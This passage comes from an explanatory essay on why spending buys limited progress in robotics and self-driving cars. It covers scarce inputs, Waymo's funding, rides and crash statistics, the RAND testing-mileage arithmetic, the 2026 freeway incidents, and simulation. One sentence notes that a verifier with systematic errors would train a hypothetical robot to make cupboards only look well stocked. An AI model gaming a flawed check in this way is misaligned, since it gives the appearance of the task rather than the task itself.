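**Inputs for sale at a rising price.** A robotics company that needs recorded demonstrations can hire more people to steer its robots. Each demonstration tends to cost more as the company runs out of skilled operators and easy situations to record. More money still buys more data, so this is a case of diminishing returns that a big enough budget can overcome.

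**Inputs that also need calendar time.** Money can shorten the wait for these inputs only down to some minimum. A self-driving car company can collect road miles faster by running more cars at once, but it still gets only one winter a year. If it changes the software, the miles driven on the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

**Inputs that need someone else's permission.** A regulator decides whether to issue a permit, and a business decides whether an AI developer may see its private records. The developer can spend more on its application or offer but may still be refused. Progress stays flat until the decision and may then jump.

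**A missing verifier.** If nobody can tell whether an attempt succeeded, a company can pay for more attempts but won't learn more from them. It can pay researchers to look for a way to check results, but it can't know beforehand whether they will find one. Where the advance preparation Wei describes would be enough, such as writing an answer key, the verifier is expensive but money can buy it.

An invented example shows how much the differences matter. All its numbers are made up. A company is developing a robot that restocks medicine cupboards in hospitals. It has K = 10 and T = 1, where one unit of T is 10,000 informative trials, so Y is 1.82. It then raises another $7 million. If it spends this on compute and engineers, K doubles to 20 and Y rises to 1.90. If it spends the money on trials, the result depends on why they are scarce:

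| Why trials are scarce | What happens after the company spends $7 million on trials | T | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations cost $100 each for the next 10,000, then $200, then $400 | It buys 30,000 demonstrations | 4 | 5.71 |
| Nobody knows whether a cupboard was well stocked until six months later | It runs 30,000 trials at once and waits | 1 for six months, then 4 | 1.82, then 5.71 |
| The hospital's board has not allowed the robot onto the wards | It prepares 30,000 trials and can't start them | 1 until the board agrees | 1.82 until then |
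| No one can say what a well-stocked cupboard is | It makes 30,000 attempts and learns nothing from them | 1 | 1.82 |

The last row changes if the company has a poor verifier instead of none. Suppose an automatic check is right 60% of the time, with random mistakes. Good attempts pass 60% of the time and bad ones 40%, a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 100 for a perfect check. The number of attempts needed for an equally precise measurement rises with the square of the ratio between those gaps, which is 5. For a robot that succeeds about half the time, 25 attempts therefore give as much information as one properly checked attempt. The 30,000 attempts count as 1,200, T becomes 1.12 and Y becomes 2.01, so more money would help, but slowly. If the check's mistakes are systematic, for instance because it passes any cupboard that looks full, more attempts only train the robot to make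 cupboards look full, even with the wrong medicines.

A constraint can also move from one category to another. If pharmacists can judge cupboards on sight for $20 each, the company can buy the verification it lacked, and checking 30,000 attempts costs $600,000. If the board refuses, the company can approach another hospital, so a single refusal limits it less when there are many hospitals to ask.

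The constraint can also move to the other input. If the board agrees and opens enough wards to raise T to 100 while K stays at 10, Y is 18.2. Doubling the number of trials again would raise Y only to 19.0, but doubling compute and engineers would raise it to 33.3. Spending on compute and engineers, which did almost nothing before the board's decision, would now help the company most.

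## Self-driving cars: what was spent and what it bought

Google started working on self-driving cars in 2009 and later turned the project into a separate company, Waymo. Google's parent company, Alphabet, still owns most of Waymo, which runs the leading robotaxi service in the United States. Robotaxis are taxis that drive themselves, usually with nobody in the driver's seat.

In its early years, Google's self-driving car project went through several designs without producing a business. According to *How Waymo outlasted the competition and made robo-taxis a real business* (Meyer, 2024), Google first built a system that let drivers release the controls and take over when necessary, then decided that this was unsafe. In 2015 it began building its own two-seat car with no pedals or steering wheel, and in 2017 it went back to modifying ordinary cars. In October 2020, Waymo opened a service to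 the public in part of the Phoenix area without safety drivers, the employees who sit at the wheel and take over if the car makes a mistake.

### The money

Most companies have never published what they spent on self-driving cars, and the published figures cover different things. Anyone using public data can only add up the spending on a few large programmes and treat the total as a minimum.

Alphabet alone funded Waymo until 2020. Waymo raised about $3 billion in 2020, $2.5 billion in 2021 and $5.6 billion in 2024, with Alphabet among the investors each time. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth*. The four rounds total about $27 billion. In October 2026 Waymo borrowed $5 billion, its first debt, as Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*.

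Nearly three-fifths of the $27 billion came in that last round, when Waymo was already providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Most of the outside money therefore came after the cars worked, so it can't be the reason they do. Waymo said it would use the new money to expand to more cities. Much of it will presumably pay for cars and depots, which don't count as investment in the sense used here.

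Alphabet reports Waymo's results as part of a segment called Other Bets, which also includes an internet service and other small businesses. The segment's operating loss was about $4.1 billion in 2023 and $4.4 billion in 2024. Hong reports that it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. If that whole quarterly loss were Waymo's, it would be about $315 per ride at 500,000 rides a week. The true figure is lower because the other businesses lose money too, and the loss also includes research and preparations in cities that have no service yet.

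### The programmes that ended

Several other companies spent large sums and then stopped:

- **Uber** gave up its self-driving programme in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona.
- **Argo AI**, a start-up that Ford and Volkswagen funded, closed in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off.
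- **Apple** cancelled its car in February 2024. The *New York Times* put the cost at more than $10 billion. Meyer notes that the project never reached the point of testing on public roads without safety drivers.
- **Cruise**, which belonged to General Motors (GM), got further. In 2023 it had permission to sell driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. That October one of its cars hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Regulators made Cruise suspend its driverless service in the city, and it soon halted operations nationwide. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money that expansion would take and the growing competition.

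Waymo's first three funding rounds, Cruise, Apple and Ford's write-off add up to about $34 billion. The industry's total must be higher, because this sum leaves out Alphabet's spending before 2020, Volkswagen's share of Argo AI, Uber, Tesla and all the Chinese companies. The sum also mixes money raised, money spent and a loss on an investment. It is unknown how much went to improving the driving software rather than to cars and offices.

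Apple and GM each spent about as much as Waymo raised between 2020 and 2024, and neither has a robotaxi service. This counts against the idea that a large enough budget brings success. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Waymo also had a decade of Alphabet's money before 2020. Cruise was already carrying passengers when the accident happened, so GM may have stopped shortly before its money would have paid off.

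### Waymo's rides

Waymo provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, in Phoenix, San Francisco and part of Los Angeles. By February 2026 it provided more than 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas, so the number had doubled about every seven months. Waymo aimed to reach one million a week by the end of 2026, which would require roughly the same rate of growth.

Growth seems to have slowed instead. Waymo's latest count dates from a statement in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown*. In late October the figure was still "more than 500,000", now across 15 metropolitan areas, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. TechCrunch was using the same figure in early December, according to UA.News's *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Waymo may have grown since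 June without publishing a new number.

Ride counts can be checked in California, where robotaxi companies must report them to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That was its best month in the state and 50% more than in September 2025. But the weekly average was only about 8% above the previous peak, in April, and rides in the third quarter were 3% below the second. Hubbard links the weak summer to Waymo's suspension of freeway driving, which lasted more than two months and ended in late July.

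Waymo's fleet size gives a rough idea of how far it was from a million rides a week. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month*, cites city-by-city figures from Bloomberg for 1 September that add up to at least 3,800 cars, more than 2,100 of them in the San Francisco area and Los Angeles. California's 357,000 rides a week work out at no more than 170 per car, or 24 a day. If cars in the rest of the country were as busy, 3,800 would provide about 650,000 rides a week. A million would take about 5,900 cars, so Waymo would have had to add some 2,000 in four months. It publishes no exact fleet size and may have added many, but the target looked hard to reach.

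Herger's own estimate is much higher, at around four million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week. He assumes that 1.4 million of those monthly rides are in the San Francisco area alone. The regulator's total for all of California, including Los Angeles, was only slightly above that in Waymo's best month, so his estimate is almost certainly too high.

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, 18% more than in the second, but 47.9% of those miles had no rider on board, up from 41.1%. Some empty driving is unavoidable, because a taxi has to reach its next customer. Hubbard suggests several reasons for the larger share of empty miles: Waymo added cars faster than customers, prepared to serve new areas, and may have spread its cars less efficiently while freeway access was returning. Nobody can tell from the data which mattered most. Waymo earned fares on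 only about half the miles its cars drove, but still had to pay for electricity and tyre wear on the rest.

### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Other operators publish less information than Waymo, and they publish different kinds. The table uses their latest results and announcements, along with vehicle registers and trackers.

| Operator | Paid rides | Vehicles | Distance driven | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
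| Waymo | More than 500,000 a week (2026) | At least 3,800 (September 2026) | 271 million driverless miles (to June 2026) | 15 |
| Tesla | No count | 1,507 registered in Texas (17 November 2026) | 10 million miles, perhaps partly supervised (December 2026) | Five in Texas, plus Florida |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | No total | No count | 242 million miles, partly supervised (October 2026) | 30, including test sites |
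| Pony AI | No total | 2,768 (September 2026) | No total | Aims for 20 by the end of 2026 |

Tesla began robotaxi rides in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars, according to UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles*. It started driverless service in Dallas in April 2026. In September it began offering public rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel, and on 19 November it extended them to Dallas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

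Tesla's registered fleet in Texas grew from 42 vehicles in late May 2026, when the state first published its register of automated vehicles, to 1,302 by 10 November, five more than Waymo's, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). A week later, after Tesla registered 200 Cybercabs in a day, it had 1,507 vehicles and Waymo had 1,321, according to *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026).

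Registering a car only gives permission to run it, and Teslarati points out that the register doesn't show how many cars are carrying riders. Waymo's entries suggest that the gap between the two can be large. By Bloomberg's figures, it had around 500 cars in the Texas cities on 1 September, while the register listed 1,297 ten weeks later. Some of that difference may be growth, but some of the registered cars were probably parked, in testing or waiting for a launch.

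Tesla's mileage is a better measure of use, and it is small. On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether this included miles with a supervisor in the car or test drives before paid service began. Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so Tesla's total is at most about a fifth of what Waymo drives in three months.

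The largest operator in China is Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu. Baidu (2026) reports that the service had reached 30 cities by October and that its cars drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. That is about 21 million miles, fewer than Waymo drove in California alone. The 30 cities include London and Hong Kong, where Apollo Go was still testing and had no paying passengers yet. Baidu also reports that driverless rides in Shenzhen grew by about 170% in one quarter, but it gives neither the starting number nor a national total, so Apollo Go's rides can't be compared with Waymo's.

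Baidu also doesn't split its latest distance figure into supervised and driverless driving. In the second quarter its running total was more than 350 million kilometres, more than 240 million of them fully driverless, according to Asianet Newsable's *BIDU's GPU Cloud Revenue Soars 283% In Q2*.

Pony AI, a smaller Chinese company, had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its quarterly results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). It reports revenue instead of total rides. Its robotaxi revenue rose 165% in a year to $17.8 million for the quarter, and the company as a whole had an adjusted operating loss of $58.3 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?*. Part of the revenue came from delivering vehicles to partners rather than from fares. WeRide, another Chinese operator, is also growing quickly and losing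 money, according to *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网.

Spending is also hard to compare. Chinese companies mostly supply the technology and leave much of the cost of owning and running the cars to carmakers, ride-hailing platforms and local fleet operators, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Two companies could therefore put the same number of cars on the road and report very different losses.

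### What company heads predicted

In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Members of the public were first able to ride without a safety driver in 2020, initially in only part of one metropolitan area.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, missed by more when he said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Its service began in 2025 with about a dozen supervised cars, and the fleet had grown to just over 1,300 by December 2026, according to the platform Robotaxi Tracker. Musk assumed that a software update would turn cars Tesla had already sold into robotaxis, but Tesla didn't have software that could drive them unsupervised.

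Recent forecasts have covered shorter periods and been more accurate. Pony AI needed another 732 cars in the last three months of 2026 to meet its target. In October 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, promised that the Cybercab would launch in Dallas the following month, and it did. In February Waymo said it was "laying the groundwork" for service in more than 20 additional cities in 2026, including Tokyo and London. By early December it had expanded from six metropolitan areas to 15, all in the United States. Whether it kept its promise depends on what counts as laying the groundwork.

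Brin and Musk predicted when cars would be able to do something no car could yet do. Elluswamy and Pony AI's managers predicted how fast they could roll out cars that already drove themselves. That depends on factories, permits and money, which companies have more experience planning for.

### Service areas and remote staff

The robotaxis in these figures drive only in some places. Engineers call Waymo's system Level 4, meaning that it drives without human supervision but only within set limits. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could. Waymo's main limit is its service area. Before opening a new area, Waymo uses cars with human drivers to map the streets in detail, including lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, and to test the software there. Its robotaxis then compare what their sensors detect with the map, and they don't accept trips that leave the area.

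These areas are growing but still cover little of the country. The figures Herger passes on add up to about 1,600 square miles on 1 September, and Waymo added almost 250 more in five cities in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The total is roughly the size of Delaware, the second-smallest American state. Service inside an area can also change, as it did in November, when Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its cities after California banned its cars from freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

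Remote assistance is the other support that a passenger doesn't see. When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, such as cones that seem to close every lane, it can send a request to an employee, who looks at the camera pictures and answers a question or suggests a path. The car still does the driving, unlike in teleoperation, where a person steers the vehicle from a distance.

Hubbard's California data include 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, about four for every 100 rides, or one for every 206 miles driven. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so stops increased in proportion to total miles, including those driven without passengers. This isn't a failure rate, because the cars may have stopped in some situations they could have handled. But unless they stop for help less often, Waymo will have to pay for more remote assistance as it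 expands.

### Why rides per week measure deployment

Weekly rides measure how widely a company has deployed its cars, not how well they drive. A company can double its rides by doubling its fleet, without improving the software. It can also lose rides for reasons that have little to do with driving ability. Waymo's rides in California fell in July and August, probably because of the freeway suspension and weak demand.

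Self-driving cars may also be able to drive in more cities than they serve. In May 2024 Aman Nalavade, a product manager at Waymo, told Meyer that the driving system could generalise to "dozens more cities tomorrow" but that the company preferred to build a valuable service in its existing cities. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and 30 months later Waymo was in 15 cities. If he was right, the ride figures for 2024 understated what the cars could do. To judge this, an outsider would need to know how often the cars make mistakes on unfamiliar roads and in unfamiliar weather, which ride counts don't include.

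When Argo AI closed in late 2022, there was good reason to call the field a failure, because more than a decade of spending had produced small services in a few cities. That judgement is now out of date for Waymo, which provides at least ten times as many rides as in May 2024 and, on its own figures, has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's deployment is a late success within its service areas, but the spending has not yet produced an economic return. The Alphabet segment that includes Waymo is losing more money than a year ago, and the Chinese companies that publish separate results also lose money. Cars that can drive anywhere, which many people understood the early promises to mean, are still delayed.

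The timing doesn't suggest that progress kept pace with spending. Waymo sold hardly any driverless rides in its first 11 years, and then its weekly total rose tenfold in about two. A long delay between spending and results would produce this pattern. So would a bottleneck that eased some time before 2024. For example, testing the cars thoroughly enough to remove the safety driver may have taken years regardless of budget.

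## Why rare failures make driving expensive to test

Before a company takes the safety driver out of its cars, it needs good reason to believe that the cars will seldom hurt anyone. It can drive them and count the crashes, but human drivers crash so seldom that a useful comparison takes a very long time. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million vehicle miles, or one per 92 million miles. A robotaxi with ten times that death rate would still finish almost every test drive without a death.

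Driving one test mile is cheap, but nearly every mile ends without a failure, so a single mile reveals little about whether a car is safe. The same problem arises in training a model whose attempts all get the same score. Testing is expensive because it takes so many miles to tell a safe car from a dangerous one.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out this number for RAND, an American research organisation. Suppose a car drives n miles and nobody dies. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, and assume that the miles are independent of one another. The chance of getting through all n miles without a death is then

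(1 − F)ⁿ

For a car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver, F is 0.0000000109. We want n to be so large that such a car would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. A clean record then gives us 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than the human one. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, and when F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. So

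n = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in N miles, cars must drive about 3N miles without a single case. To rule out a rate of one failure per 92 million miles, they must drive about 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

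The required mileage depends on how confident we want to be. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would lower the requirement to about 64 million miles, while 99% confidence would raise it to about 420 million. These figures assume no deaths during testing. If one person dies, the same method requires about 435 million miles at 95% confidence.

Even a clean record over 275 million miles shows only that the car is no worse than the average driver. Showing that it is better takes far more driving, because the tester has to distinguish two small numbers that lie close together. If H is the human rate and λ is the car's rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

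n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The first constant sets the confidence at 95%, and the second gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The gap between the car's death rate and that of human drivers is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the miles needed. A car that causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to show it. If it causes only 5% fewer, it would need 215 billion miles, which would take the hundred test cars nearly 10,000 years.

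The numbers are much smaller for more common events:

| What the tester wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's rate is no higher than this, given a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
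| The car's rate is 20% lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A company can therefore measure injuries long before it can measure deaths. It is reasonable to assume that a car that injures fewer people also kills fewer, but the company can't test this until its cars have driven many more miles.

Kalra and Paddock consider their figures optimistic because they assumed a known, fixed death rate for human drivers, although that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They conclude that developers also need other methods, such as simulation and tests of chosen situations, and that some uncertainty will remain even then. The website Driverless Future calls their conclusion untenable and says the statistical argument contains major mistakes. The arithmetic is standard, but it is limited because it uses only miles and deaths, while engineers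 also learn from near misses and from knowing how the car works.

If we assume a test mile costs $2, 275 million miles would cost $550 million, which several of the companies that gave up could have paid. Eleven billion miles would cost $22 billion, somewhat less than Waymo has raised from investors. A company would also need years to drive the miles, and it could not change its software during that time.

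Waymo's cars now drive about 50 million miles a quarter, nine times as many as RAND's hypothetical fleet, so time has become less of a problem for the company. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take less than a year and a half, but driving 11 billion would still take more than 50 years.

### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the number in RAND's first calculation. Those miles don't settle how the cars' rate of fatal crashes compares with that of human drivers. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, and it says it hasn't driven enough in its areas to detect a difference.

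Waymo has driven enough to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. Crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82% less common. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% less common. Waymo had about three, while human drivers would have had about 58. All of these figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

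The comparison depends on the human benchmark. Waymo starts with police-recorded crashes and estimated miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Location matters a great deal, since the benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. Finally, Waymo raises the human injury figure because the American road safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

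That last correction favours Waymo, but without it the human figure would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The airbag comparison doesn't use this correction.

Other objections are harder to answer:

- **The average driver is a low standard.** The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. In a study with Waymo covering 25 million miles, the reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models.
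- **Waymo's cars are often empty.** They never carry a driver who could get hurt, and almost half their miles in California last summer had no passenger either. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board.
- **The roads are easier.** Analysts whom Quartz (2026) cites note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The benchmark also takes no account of the time of day, and none of the five cities in the comparison has much snow.

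Waymo's researchers have published journal papers comparing its cars with human drivers. The most recent covers 56.7 million miles, over which the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Although the papers were peer-reviewed, Waymo's own researchers chose the method.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made an independent comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the crashes that companies had reported to the government from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and cases that weren't real crashes, which left 736 crashes with the automation switched on. They kept the 159 that they judged, from the descriptions, an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver,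 over about 50 million miles.

By this count Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure almost matches Waymo's own, which is good evidence that Waymo's method doesn't produce the gap. The reduction in all crashes was less consistent across cities, at 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, on a small sample. The figures for all crashes depend on the researchers' judgement of which minor crashes a person would report, while those for injury crashes depend less on judgement.

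IIHS could not do the same for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS researchers think the federal reporting system is too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

### Why new software weakens old evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that the same car drives all the miles. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software, which the company pools because splitting them would leave too little data for each. The pooled total is a fair measure of what Waymo's cars have done so far, but it is weaker evidence about the latest version.

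At 4 million miles a week, the pace Waymo gave earlier in 2026, a new software version would drive 16 million miles in its first four weeks. If nobody had a serious injury in that time, we could be 95% confident by the 3N rule that its serious-injury rate was below 0.19 per million miles, compared with the human benchmark of 0.21. So a month without a serious injury is barely enough to show that the new version is safer than a human driver, and it can't show that it is as safe as the old version, whose rate was about 0.01.

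Changes in the rate of more common crashes take less time to detect, but still a long time. At its usual rate, Waymo would have about 11 injury crashes in those four weeks. If the new version raised the rate by half, it would have about 16. Even if the rate didn't change, Waymo would have 16 or more about 8% of the time, so it could easily miss a real increase or mistake chance for one.

Miles driven on older software still provide some evidence about a new version, since most of the software stays the same, but nobody knows how much. If each old mile counted as half a new one after a major change, Waymo's 271 million miles would count as about 136 million. Its fleet would have to drive for another eight months to get back to 275 million, and by then the company would probably have changed the software again.

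Waymo therefore tests each candidate software version with a range of methods against fixed criteria before release, rather than waiting for crash statistics. It uses the crash record afterwards to check that this process works. The process has worked well on city streets but worked less well on freeways in 2026.

### The freeway halt of November 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars in the Phoenix area drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo stopped freeway rides that month and recalled about 3,900 cars in June. Recalling robotaxis mostly means changing their software.

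*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives Waymo's own description of the fault. The cars could enter a construction zone at speed because they failed to recognise it, or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, a car may have detected the roadworks and driven in anyway.

Waymo resumed freeway rides in July. From the beginning of October, its cars entered closed freeway lanes another 11 times, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). In early November, three cars drove into roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Accounts differ on the dates, and Infobae dates an incursion by three cars to 9 November, three days after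 Waymo changed its cars' operating limits to keep them away from freeway closures.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department noted the incidents had continued after Waymo's earlier fixes. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities, and in late November it recalled about 4,500 cars. The ban will last until Waymo shows the department it has corrected the problem, and Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* reports no return date. Waymo continues to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

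Roadworks are common, but failures there belong to the long tail because each arrangement of moved cones, temporary barriers and workers waving their arms is rare. It also won't match the map the car carries. A fix may work for the arrangements in the company's records and fail on the next one. Other recalls had a similar cause. In December 2025 Waymo recalled cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing, and in May 2026 it recalled cars that slowed for a flooded lane but didn't stop. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others.

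Waymo's crash statistics could not have revealed the freeway problem, because they cover only surface streets and, according to Waymo, the incursions on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. Incursions are far more common than fatal crashes. If the cars drove about 23 million miles between the start of October and 9 November, they entered a closed lane about once every 2 million miles. By the 3N rule, they would have to drive about 6 million miles without an incursion to show that a fix had lowered that rate. Waymo's whole fleet drives that far in two weeks, but doing so on freeways would mean driving passengers past real road crews, which the regulator has forbidden.

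### The curse of rarity and the march of nines

Dangerous situations are rare, which makes it hard both to train a self-driving car and to test it. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that this rarity is the underlying cause of many of the field's problems, including perceiving and predicting what other road users do, deciding how to respond, and checking that the car is safe.

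Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in its cities is fewer than four injury crashes per million miles. A company that wanted to train a model on recordings of a thousand such crashes would have to record about 265 million miles of ordinary driving, almost all of it uneventful.

Uneventful miles can also make training harder. Each training step follows an average over many examples, and if most of them add only random noise, that noise can drown out the few that matter. Liu and Feng prove that, under certain assumptions, leaving out the examples that cancel out on average doesn't change the expected result and reduces the variance (the amount of random scatter) to at most ρ times its original value, where ρ is the share of examples that matter. If that share is one in a thousand, a developer could reach the same precision with as little as a thousandth of the data. But the developer has to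 recognise which moments matter, which is fairly easy for a near miss and much harder for a situation nobody has thought of.

A system that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that each further nine takes about the same amount of work, and that Tesla's team got through perhaps two or three in his five years there. Human drivers go without a death on about 99.9999989% of their miles, which is seven nines.

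This is one engineer's impression, not a measurement. If it is right, the same effort always cuts the remaining failures by a factor of ten, so spending on better driving keeps helping, but with steeply diminishing returns. Showing that a car fails less than once in a thousand trials takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and each extra nine of reliability multiplies that by ten. So even if each nine takes the same engineering effort, at some point the number of miles needed for testing becomes the main limit. This may be why a car that drives impressively in a demonstration can still be many years from carrying passengers without a driver.

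### Simulation and learned world models

A simulator changes the price of a trial because it doesn't have to wait for rare events. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in a million miles, and a car fails to stop 1% of the time. That makes one accident in 100 million miles. On the road, a company would expect to drive 100 million miles before seeing it happen once. In a simulator it can run the scene 1,000 times in an afternoon and see about ten failures. The company then calculates

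failure rate = how often the situation occurs × how often the car fails in it

and adds up the results for every situation on its list. It takes the first number from road records and the second from the simulator.

The method has two weaknesses. First, if simulated children are slightly easier to see than real ones, the car might fail 1% of the time in simulation but 3% of the time on the road. The estimate would then be three times too low, and running the scene a million more times wouldn't correct it. Second, the total leaves out any situation missing from the list, however dangerous it is.

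The simplest simulators replay a recorded drive and change something, such as the speed of another car. A learned world model is an AI model that has learned from recordings how scenes develop, so it can also generate new scenes and respond to what the simulated car does. In February 2026 Waymo presented a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Waymo's model generates both camera images and laser-sensor readings for events that its cars would hardly ever meet, such as a tornado. World models produce more test situations at lower cost. But a model that learned from ordinary recordings was trained on few examples of the rare events it has to imitate, so the curse of rarity applies to the simulator too.

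Simulated driving can be very cheap. In 2025 Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving model entirely by having simulated cars drive among copies of themselves for 1.6 billion kilometres, nearly four times the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by mid-2026. One computer with eight graphics chips simulated 42 years of driving in an hour. The model then did better than earlier systems on three standard tests, including some based on recorded traffic, though it had never learned from human driving. It did not drive a real car, and the simulator supplied the location of everything, so the model never had to recognise objects, such as a traffic cone seen through a dirty lens.

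The evidence that simulated results carry over to roads is thinner. The strongest evidence would be a prediction from simulation that real driving later confirmed. In 2023 Feng, Liu and colleagues came closer than most to this when they put a real automated car on two test tracks among simulated traffic trained to create dangerous situations. They reported that this measured the car's crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. The car, the road surface and the physics were real, but a model controlled the other vehicles, and real traffic may be dangerous in ways the model didn't reproduce.

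Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software driving in their place. Its car avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that started it, and 82% when it replaced the other vehicle. Because the test included only crashes that human drivers had, it doesn't reveal new kinds of crash that only a computer would cause, like driving through a line of cones.

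Waymo's low crash rate on city streets is indirect evidence that simulation works, because the company uses simulated miles to prepare its cars. Outsiders cannot tell how much simulation contributed, since Waymo also tests with human drivers. The freeway incidents are evidence against it. Waymo judged its software ready to return to freeways in July, but by October the cars were driving into closed lanes again. Its tests, simulated or not, had failed to represent the roadworks that the cars then met.

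### Whether bigger models need fewer miles

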